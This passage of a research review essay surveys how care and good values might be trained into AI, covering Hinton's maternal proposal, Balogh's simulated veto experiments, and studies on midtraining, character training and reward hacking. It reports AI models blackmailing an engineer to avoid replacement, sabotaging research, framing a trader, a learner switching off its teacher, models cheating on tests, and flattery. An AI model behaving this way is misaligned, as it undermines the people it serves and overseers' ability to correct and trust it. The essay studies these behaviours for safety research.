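Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, told CNN that maternal instincts were the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, no matter how powerful it is. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. An opinion piece on TechCentral.ie calls the maternal metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine.

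The charge of sexism is a fair criticism of the metaphor but leaves Hinton's proposal largely intact. Titi monkey fathers do most of the carrying, and Hinton could say "parental" without changing his argument. Li's objection is more serious, because a baby has no say in how its mother runs the household. Their disagreement depends largely on whether people can stay in charge of systems much smarter than themselves. If they can, they have little reason to accept the position of infants, but if they can't, whether those systems care about people matters more than who is formally in control.

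### Raising a machine and depending on one

The writer Brian Christian thinks that AI training has already been moving towards a caregiving relationship. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises his 2025 essay *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*. Programmers first wrote a system's behaviour by hand. Later they designed rewards for it, then had it learn from demonstrations, and then from people's judgements of which behaviour was preferable. Writing rules by hand is closest to describing care to a system, and giving demonstrations is closest to showing it care. Rewards and human judgements let a system practise and find out how well it did.

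Christian compares training an AI to raising a child, because both aim to produce an agent that can act by itself in a changing world. He also sees a similarity to caregiving in that AI may have to look after people once it becomes more capable than they are. He warns that it might do this badly by spoiling them. A good carer sometimes refuses people what they want now for their own good.

For example, if a student asks a chatbot to write his essay, training on his immediate approval will favour writing it, but a good teacher would help him write it himself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose work Christian draws on, likewise thinks that caregivers should support the other person's growing independence rather than aim for a fixed outcome. But an AI system that overrides people's wishes for their own good could do great harm if it misjudges what is good for them. Li's concern about agency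 also applies here.

Rousse is more concerned with people's capacity to care than with AI's. He starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about "human enfeeblement", in which people let machines run their civilisation and gradually forget how to do it themselves. Rousse thinks they would also lose the ability to care. He treats care as a set of skills rather than a feeling. These skills are noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. He argues that people have to keep practising these skills, and that an AI system that settles every choice for them takes away their chances to practise.

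An older sister can't learn to soothe a baby if a machine always does it for her. But Rousse's argument is philosophical and offers no measurements, and the animal studies are mostly about how care develops, not whether it fades through disuse. He also points out that care in his sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too, so an AI system would also have to care about the right things.

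### Balogh's water world

In November 2025, an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had started work on his proposal, and he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint by Balogh (2026), reports this exchange and Hinton's repetition of the proposal in Vienna in October 2026. Balogh argues that someone has to raise a machine as a child before it can act as a mother. He built a small simulated world in which one neural network (the "mother", here called the teacher) teaches another (the "child", here called the learner).

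In this world, people become thirsty and ask for water. The learner has two steps to serve each request, and the water may be clean or poisoned. The learner can give someone the water, replace it, do its own task, or do a faster version of that task that uses up the remaining time. It earns 3 points of thanks for bringing clean water and a separate reward for its own task. Balogh compares this to a child who would rather keep playing a video game than fetch someone a drink.

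Three parts control what the learner does:

- *The vocabulary of harm* is fixed from the start. It grades what happens to the person: 0 for poisoning, 0.2 for a request that goes unserved, and 1 for relief or no harm.
- *The measure of acceptability* is learned. It gives each action a value between 0 and 1 according to the worst harm the learner would have to risk afterwards, even if it chose well from then on.
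- *The veto* allows only actions with a value of at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those with the highest value. Among the allowed actions, the learner chooses whichever serves its own reward best.

The following table shows why the measure has to look ahead. The water is poisoned and two steps remain.

| Action | Grade of the immediate result | Value when looking ahead | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
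| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do the fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Do its own task for one step | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Doing its own task harms no one at first, but afterwards the learner can only poison the person or leave the request unserved.

Penalizing the learner for harm would not work as well as a veto. If the penalty for neglecting a request were 100 points, the learner would neglect the request whenever its own task earned more than 103. A task worth 110 points would leave it with 10 after the penalty, compared with 3 for bringing water. Balogh proves that a fixed penalty is enough only if the learner's own rewards have a known limit.

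During training, the teacher stops any harmful action, gives the learner no reward for it and does the right thing instead. Balogh also tried having the teacher just correct the mistakes, without ending the learner's turn. This protected the thirsty person, but the learner didn't learn to help because the teacher did the work for it.

### Why the recipient has to affect learning

Balogh's first theorem concerns a learner that adjusts itself only to increase its own expected reward:

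J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable settings, r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If we relabel poisoning as good and relief as bad, the changes to θ that increase J stay the same, because the labels don't appear in J. A learner that starts from the same settings will therefore go through the same training and behave the same way. When Balogh reversed every label in his simulation, the result was bit-for-bit identical.

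A learner without a measure of acceptability neglects people but does not target them for harm. In one test, such a network left requests unserved at a rate of 0.354 per step. It rarely brought anyone water, which is the only reason it rarely poisoned anyone.

The theorem is simple, and Balogh states its limits. It doesn't rule out that richer training could produce care, or that what a language model has learned about care could have an effect. It also doesn't apply to a mouse whose reward cells fire when she touches a pup, because the pup then affects her reward. Thanks could similarly affect the reward of Balogh's learner, but they stop being enough once its own task gives more reward.

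### What the learner kept after its teacher left

In his main test, which he planned and registered in advance, Balogh trained the learner with two people. Its values all started at 0.5 and moved a tenth of the way towards the correct ones at each update. After 16 updates, the largest error was

0.5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.09

This was below Balogh's limit of 0.1, so he removed the teacher. He then put the learner in a world with four people and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, the minimum possible. Some harm was unavoidable because the water could already be poisoned with only one step left.

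The learner could deal with new people because its measure used 27 roles instead of names. The roles describe things such as whether someone needs help, how much time is left and what the water is like. An earlier learner that had learned the names of two people failed with a new person in a quarter to a third of cases.

Balogh also tested what happens when another voice influences the measure by always insisting that everything is fine. If that voice has weight f, the value of leaving a request unserved moves towards

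0.2 × (1 − f) + 1 × f

This reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. At a weight of 0.40, the veto began to allow wrong actions after 27 updates. Across the four highest weights tested, wrong choices became noticeable only 129 to 535 updates after the guarantee failed, so someone who judged the learner only by its behaviour would have missed the problem until then.

False reports were more damaging. Balogh gave learners a new action that concealed unmet requests. A learner whose measure relied on reports took this action on almost every step, causing real harm of 0.264 per step while reported harm stayed at zero. Like the macaque with her toy, it had become attached to a sign of welfare. Another learner, whose measure relied on what actually happened to people, kept harm at the minimum.

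In another experiment, Balogh let further training change how the network represented situations internally, but accepted a change only if the network could still make every required judgement with a safe margin. Networks trained under this rule caused no avoidable harm across 486 trial episodes.

Another pre-registered test, which used a measure based only on immediate results, did not pass as a whole. Balogh had set one harm limit below the unavoidable level, so no learner could have met it. But one run in five also caused a lot of avoidable harm, because the measure counted it as acceptable for the learner to do its own task while the water was poisoned.

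The learner also switched its teacher off when it had the chance, if thanks were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. The veto did not protect the teacher. Hinton claims that a learner would choose to keep its own care, but Balogh has no general result on this, so the claim remains untested.

The guarantees hold only if people define harm correctly, the learner correctly predicts the consequences of its actions, the roles cover every relevant difference, and nothing tampers with the veto or the rule for updating the measure. Even letting two people ask for water at once, or limiting the supply, made the old roles inadequate. A language model would first have to work out from ordinary speech who needs what. The work is also a single-author preprint about a finite world, so it is far from a method for training real systems.

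Balogh's approach combines describing care with training it. People specify what counts as harm and train the learner to judge which actions lead to it. In the main test, however, the correct values came from a calculation based on a complete model of the world, not from the learner's trial and error. The learner did discover how to replace poisoned water, which nobody had demonstrated. Balogh concludes that a learner can work out how to provide care without instruction, but that the need to care has to come from elsewhere.

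### How far the comparison with animals holds

A young vervet is attracted to newborns before she has any practice caring for them. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, did not evolve under natural selection against neglecting its young, and it has no brain circuit for parenting. If practice mainly improves the skill of an animal that is already motivated to give care, we can learn little from the animal evidence about how to create that motivation in a machine. Even virgin rats that start caring for pups after a week with them seem to do so because they lose a fear that was holding back an inborn response.

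A language model instead has a vast record of human care, including nursing manuals, letters from parents and novels. Balogh compares this with his own upbringing. He learned how to be good to someone from books such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*, but the feeling that this mattered usually came from a parent.

Learning from this record is more like watching care than giving it, because nothing the model writes during this training reaches anyone, but for care that consists of words it is also partly practice. A language model learns by guessing the next word and adjusting when it is wrong. If the text is a nurse's reply to a frightened patient, the model rehearses that reply in the same medium it will later use to talk to patients. By contrast, a caged rhesus female watching a mother doesn't move her own arms, which may be why females who had only watched held their infants badly. The model's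 training still lacks the patient's reaction, so the model learns to match what the nurse wrote whether or not it helped.

The record also contains much cruelty, and the model learns to predict that too. This partly supports Hinton's idea of choosing the data carefully, and rhesus females raised by abusive mothers show that a bad example can have lasting effects. But removing every description of cruelty would also remove much of what a model could learn about how people get hurt, which a carer needs to know.

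In the rhesus experiment, watching seemed to make females willing to care but not skilful. Language models may have the opposite problem, because knowing what people need doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Egan mentions an AI model that tried to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer over an affair it had read about in an email. The model evidently had some grasp of what would hurt him, and the same knowledge could have helped it to comfort him.

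The separation between skill and motivation can be measured in Balogh's networks. In one comparison, learners with a trained veto earned an average of 22.73 points for themselves and caused no avoidable harm. A learner with the same options but no veto earned 68.67, about three times as much, and caused avoidable harm in 144 of 162 cases. This doesn't show that skill and motivation would separate in a language model, because Balogh built the judgement and the pursuit of reward as separate parts. In a language model, the same connections may serve both, so training that changes one could easily change the other.

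It is also doubtful that a veto amounts to motivation in the sense used for animals. A mouse that climbs a barrier to reach pups does more than avoid neglecting them. Balogh's learner, by contrast, does best by working first and bringing the water at the last permitted moment if its own task offers enough reward. The vocabulary also grades relief and the absence of harm equally, so when someone needs nothing, the veto never favours doing them good over leaving them alone.

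To test a language model's motivation separately from its skill, researchers would first have to show that it can help. They could then make helping conflict with another goal it has learned to pursue, and see whether it still helps when no one is checking.

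## Experiments on instilling values in AI by description, demonstration and practice

Researchers have run something like this test for blackmail and sabotage, but not for care. They give a language model a goal and an obvious but harmful way to reach it, then count how often the model takes it. A model that passes has shown restraint, but looking after someone requires much more. Studies of compassion and emotional support are closer to care in subject, but they mostly grade what a model writes to an imaginary person.

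### One unhappy student and three ways to train

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that he has failed an exam for the second time and can't face telling his parents. A reply that recognises how bad he feels and asks what worries him most about telling them is better than a list of revision techniques. A developer could use description, demonstration or practice to train a model to reply this way.

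Training by description starts from a written principle.

1. The developer writes that the model should find out what an upset person needs before offering solutions, and explains why.
2. Another model turns the principle into thousands of articles, reports and stories in which AI systems follow it.
3. The model trains on these documents by predicting each next word, as it did when it first learned language.

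Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining if it comes between a model's first training on internet text and its later training as an assistant. A developer can also put the principle in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, but that doesn't change the model itself.

Training by demonstration starts from sample replies.

1. The developer collects messages from upset people.
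2. Counsellors or a stronger model write a good reply to each message.
3. The model learns to predict the reply word by word, given the message.

Description and demonstration both train the model to reduce the same quantity, called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the word wₜ after reading the words before it. The sum usually covers every word of a document but only the reply in a demonstration, so demonstrations give the model far less text to learn from.

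Training by practice, or reinforcement learning, uses the model's own replies.

1. The model writes several replies to the student.
2. A person, or a program that plays the student, scores each reply.
3. Training makes replies that scored above average more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats.

One common method of training by practice raises or lowers the probability of each reply in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If four replies score 20, 40, 60 and 80, the average is 50, and the adjustments are proportional to −30, −10, +10 and +30. If all four replies list revision techniques and score 20, the adjustments are zero and the model learns nothing. This kind of practice can only strengthen something the model already does sometimes, so a model that never asks the student anything needs description or demonstration first.

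Demonstration and practice roughly correspond to watching care and giving it, but nothing in language model training clearly corresponds to being cared for.

### Practising on simulated people

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used practice to make a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, better at emotional support. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played people, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated a score between 0 and 100 for how the person felt. Conversations ran for up to ten turns, and the final score was the reward.

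When the small model had to write down its thoughts before each reply, training raised its average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The same algorithm without written thoughts raised the average to only 61.7, and models trained this way tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

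The gain is probably smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the people in both the training and the test, so the model may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. In everyday chat, the trained model's score rose only from 37.8 to 62.1, well below Gemini's 83.3. Rewarding a model for how someone feels at the end of a conversation can also teach it to flatter. For example, the student might feel much better if the model told him the exam was unfair, whether or not it was.

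Wang and colleagues compared their model with its starting point and with five commercial models, but not with the same model trained on sample replies. Their experiment therefore shows that practice can work, but not that it works better than demonstration. Each prompt also described the model as good at making friends feel better, so the training combined practice with description.

Other researchers deliberately combine description and practice. *Kardia-R1* (2025) rewards a model for meeting written criteria, such as emotional grounding and consistency with the user's personality, and reports better results than with conventional rewards. However, a fixed list of criteria can be too rigid, because it rewards the same behaviour throughout. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same person may need reassurance at first, then understanding,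 and practical advice only later.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar mixture in a post on protecting users' well-being. The company puts guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's system prompt and also uses reinforcement learning, with rewards that reflect both people's preferences and its own ideas about Claude's character. The table shows how often two of its 2025 models responded appropriately to conversations about suicide and self-harm when they had no system prompt.

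| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message that clearly indicates risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A longer conversation | 56% | 86% |
| A real conversation begun by an older model, sometimes badly | 36% | 91% |

The longer tests found a large difference between these models, where a test with single messages would have found almost none. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one kind of training.

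Anthropic also tested whether its models could stop flattering a user partway through a conversation. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of cases, while the smaller Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back more, did so in 37%. Some conversations may have needed no correction, so Opus didn't necessarily fail in the other 90%. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and willingness to disagree. If so, training a model to sound kind could make it a worse carer for someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

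### Documents about compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared description and demonstration as ways to instill a value close to care. For description, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 documents. For demonstration, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

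The documents were mock reports in which respected institutions found that considering animals' welfare led to better results. They presented compassion as a normal part of being a helpful AI assistant, but contained no instructions to care about animals.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then asked both models 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. Another model marked each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether the answering model noticed serious harm to animals that the question hadn't mentioned. They repeated the test after training the models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

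| Unrelated examples trained on afterwards | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, far fewer than a commercial model would receive. Brazilek and Tidmarsh still conclude that training on documents is the more robust method. The question-and-answer model improved as it trained on unrelated material, so the test must partly measure how well a model answers questions in general.

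The initial comparison was also unequal because the two models learned from different amounts of text. The documents were longer, and the question-and-answer model learned only from the answers. It was trained on about 0.19 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about compassion, while the document model was trained on 5.12 million, 27 times as many.

The scores may also be biased, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. In a separate comparison, its documents led to a score of 46.7%, while documents that Grok and Claude models wrote from the same templates led to 37.3% and 38.4%. Gemini may have written better documents, or it may have given higher marks to answers that sounded like its own writing.

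Two results are more encouraging. A model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people, whom the documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions. In another experiment, training on ordinary sample answers greatly reduced compassion for animals, but reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. The type of later training may therefore matter as much as the amount.

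### Larger models and longer training

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that language models tend to resist later training and drift back towards what they learned from their first data. This gives developers a reason to include good examples of AI behaviour in that data. In the paper's experiments, documents about well-behaved AI systems made models behave better on its tests, and documents about badly behaved ones made them behave worse.

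OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat this with a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems chose the right action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose the wrong action, and skipped this step for a third. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

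On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same. Both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI misconduct more prominent for the model, whether they described good or bad choices.

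One of these chat tests measured sustained concern for human well-being in difficult decisions about subjects such as health and education. The model trained on stories of misbehaving AI scored better than the one trained on stories of good AI. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI characters in their training stories.

The researchers also tested the models as agents, which act through software instead of only answering questions. Some of these tests, which check whether a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose, came from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. That study examined deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to reason about a written specification before it acts. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

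OpenAI used only one kind of document, and the researchers acknowledge that other documents, more documents or earlier training might work better. But 340 million tokens, a substantial amount, made little difference to how the models acted.

### Giving reasons as well as examples

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. When Anthropic published it, the company said that explaining the reasons for these intentions should make good values more likely to develop in training.

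In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help. They used fictional situations like the one in Egan's report, where a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average after different kinds of extra training.

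| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The plain examples all showed the right action in situations very close to the test, but they prevented only about a third of the misconduct. The examples with explanations, which demonstrated the action and described the values behind it, prevented most of the misconduct. To produce the explained examples, the team told Claude to think about its ethics while it wrote, then removed that instruction before training.

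The advice worked with about a 28th as much text, even though the dilemma belonged to the person asking and Claude faced no temptation. As the last step in preparing this advice, the team had Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that reasons alone made the difference.

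Training on situations close to the test has another drawback. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the models had a different starting point. Many of the stories described how an AI character thought through an ordinary difficult conversation, and none was specifically about blackmail.

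Practice in conversation alone had much less effect. Anthropic ran a small version of its usual alignment training on a smaller model, and misconduct in agentic tests fell only slightly before levelling off. Kutasov and colleagues got faster improvement by adding descriptions of software tools to the practice conversations, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. A model may need to practise in varied settings before it applies the values it shows in conversation to situations where it can take actions.

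OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents had such different effects that their content probably matters. OpenAI's documents described what AI systems did in safety tests. Anthropic's explained the character the company wanted its model to have and showed how that character reasons about ordinary life. Anthropic also then trained its model with rewards for harmless behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

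### Teaching a loving character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to give three small open models a stable personality. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. One character, "loving", was a gentle assistant with deep love for all living beings, and another was a saboteur who disguises harm as help.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered thousands of messages in character. Each small model answered the same messages normally, and the team then trained it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. After this training on demonstrations, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it on those as well.

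To find out which traits a model favoured, Maiya and colleagues told it to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, and had GLM 4.5 Air guess the trait from the reply. They did not rely on asking the models to describe themselves, because earlier research had found that such answers only weakly match how people see a model. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the loving character, so the models had come to favour much the same traits.

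The reflections seemed to make the characters more stable. The team began a conversation with a normal reply from the original model and then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier tried to identify the character from the continuation. When the training included reflections, the classifier's accuracy score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.11 and 0.20 for the other two models.

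This is good evidence that developers can train a lasting manner, but manner is only part of care. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused curtly, while the loving version gently suggested healthier approaches. Maiya and colleagues say their training changes the manner of a reply more than its content. A gentle manner would help the unhappy student, but these tests don't show whether the model would put his interests ahead of another goal, and the same method also produced the saboteur.

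### When practice rewards cheating

Practice can teach a model more than the developer intended to reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. The prompt hinted at both tricks, and training rewarded every pass.

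Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in situations that had nothing to do with programming. In one, an AI system could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor that would detect its misconduct. In another, it could frame a human trader for breaking the law so that the firm would expand its AI programme. When one kind of bad conduct leads to others, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny were replicating a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

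Jose and Stastny largely prevented the spread by changing how the training prompt described the task. They added a line saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. What a model learns from an action seems to depend on whether it treats the action as wrongdoing.

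This remedy, known as inoculation prompting, may not work. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. A model could also behave well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles the one used in its training.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same message before practice began. They trained it on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which explained that cheating helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates and became more approving of its own cheating. But when it practised without the extra line in the prompt, the bad conduct still spread.

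Misconduct spread further in models that had read the documents than in models that had not. On a combined measure of misconduct, the four training runs with documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the runs with documents would get the four highest scores only once in 126 times. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and misconduct, but they have not established this.

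Documents did change what another model learned from practice. About 19,000 of them said that AI systems that cheat on tests tend to judge moral questions by the consequences of actions. A model that read these documents and then learned to cheat judged moral questions this way much more often. Before this training, it had not strongly associated cheating with any moral theory. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations more easily than break old ones, at least at this scale. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and 200 million tokens is tiny compared with the text used in a model's initial training.

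The choice of reward is therefore very important for the model that talks to the unhappy student. If training rewarded the model for keeping him talking, it could learn to make him dependent on it. Documents that describe this as care might change how the model talks about its behaviour without stopping it from manipulating people in other ways.

### What models say and what they do

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a model's stated belief poorly predicted how it would act after more training. Kutasov and colleagues found a closer match between words and actions. Models that recalled Claude's constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed people less often. The models had been trained on different amounts of text, so training on more text could have improved all three. Later training also didn't reward Kutasov and colleagues' models for misconduct,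 whereas it did reward Jose and Stastny's.

Even Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI system in a test had a name other than Claude. It may have learned good conduct partly as a fact about a character called Claude, and so followed it less when playing a different character.

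Behavioural tests can also mislead. OpenAI warns that training a model on documents about AI safety might make it better at recognising tests, so that it behaves well only when it suspects one. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

None of these experiments measures care itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh graded written reasoning about animals, and Wang and colleagues measured how a simulated person said he felt. The blackmail tests counted harmful acts, so a model could pass all of them and still ignore the student.

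A more direct test would use a long task in which stopping to help reduces the model's reward. For example, a model could spend several simulated weeks answering messages for a university, with a reward for each request it closes. Occasionally, a routine question about a deadline would contain signs that the student is in trouble. Researchers could count how often the model stops to help and whether it checks on the student later. They could also give it the same messages without the reward to see whether a failure to help came from a lack of skill.

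### Does the order of training matter?

The best evidence for combining the routes comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained four versions of a small Claude model. One was trained only on ordinary sample conversations. The other three were also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those were then trained on carefully written examples of harmless replies or of answers about Claude's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour.

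The advantage from documents and good examples lasted throughout this practice, and the models kept improving. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the benefits add to one another. However, this is one company's report on its own models, and the versions received different amounts of training. Khursheed and colleagues, whose study Jose and Stastny summarise, found no improvement when they added documents to constitutional demonstrations.

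These results conflict less than they seem to, because the later training rewarded different things. Anthropic rewarded behaviour that agreed with the documents, and the documents' effect lasted. OpenAI rewarded success in mathematics and coding, which had little to do with the documents, and most of their effect faded. Jose and Stastny rewarded cheating, and the documents did not contain the damage. The compassion study fits this explanation less well, since one kind of unrelated training reduced compassion and another did not.

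The results favour first explaining a value and the reasons for it, then showing the model good examples, and then having it practise under rewards that agree with the explanation. Practice seems to need the most care, because a badly chosen reward can undo the earlier steps. Description can also help during practice, since adding one line to the prompt had an effect that 56,000 documents beforehand did not.

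The case for this sequence is still weaker for teaching care than for preventing misconduct. None of these experiments compared description, demonstration and practice as ways of training the same model to care for people, using equal amounts of data, or tried them in different orders. Varying the order would show whether a model learns more from an explanation after it has practised, as a new parent might get more from a childcare manual after a week with a baby.
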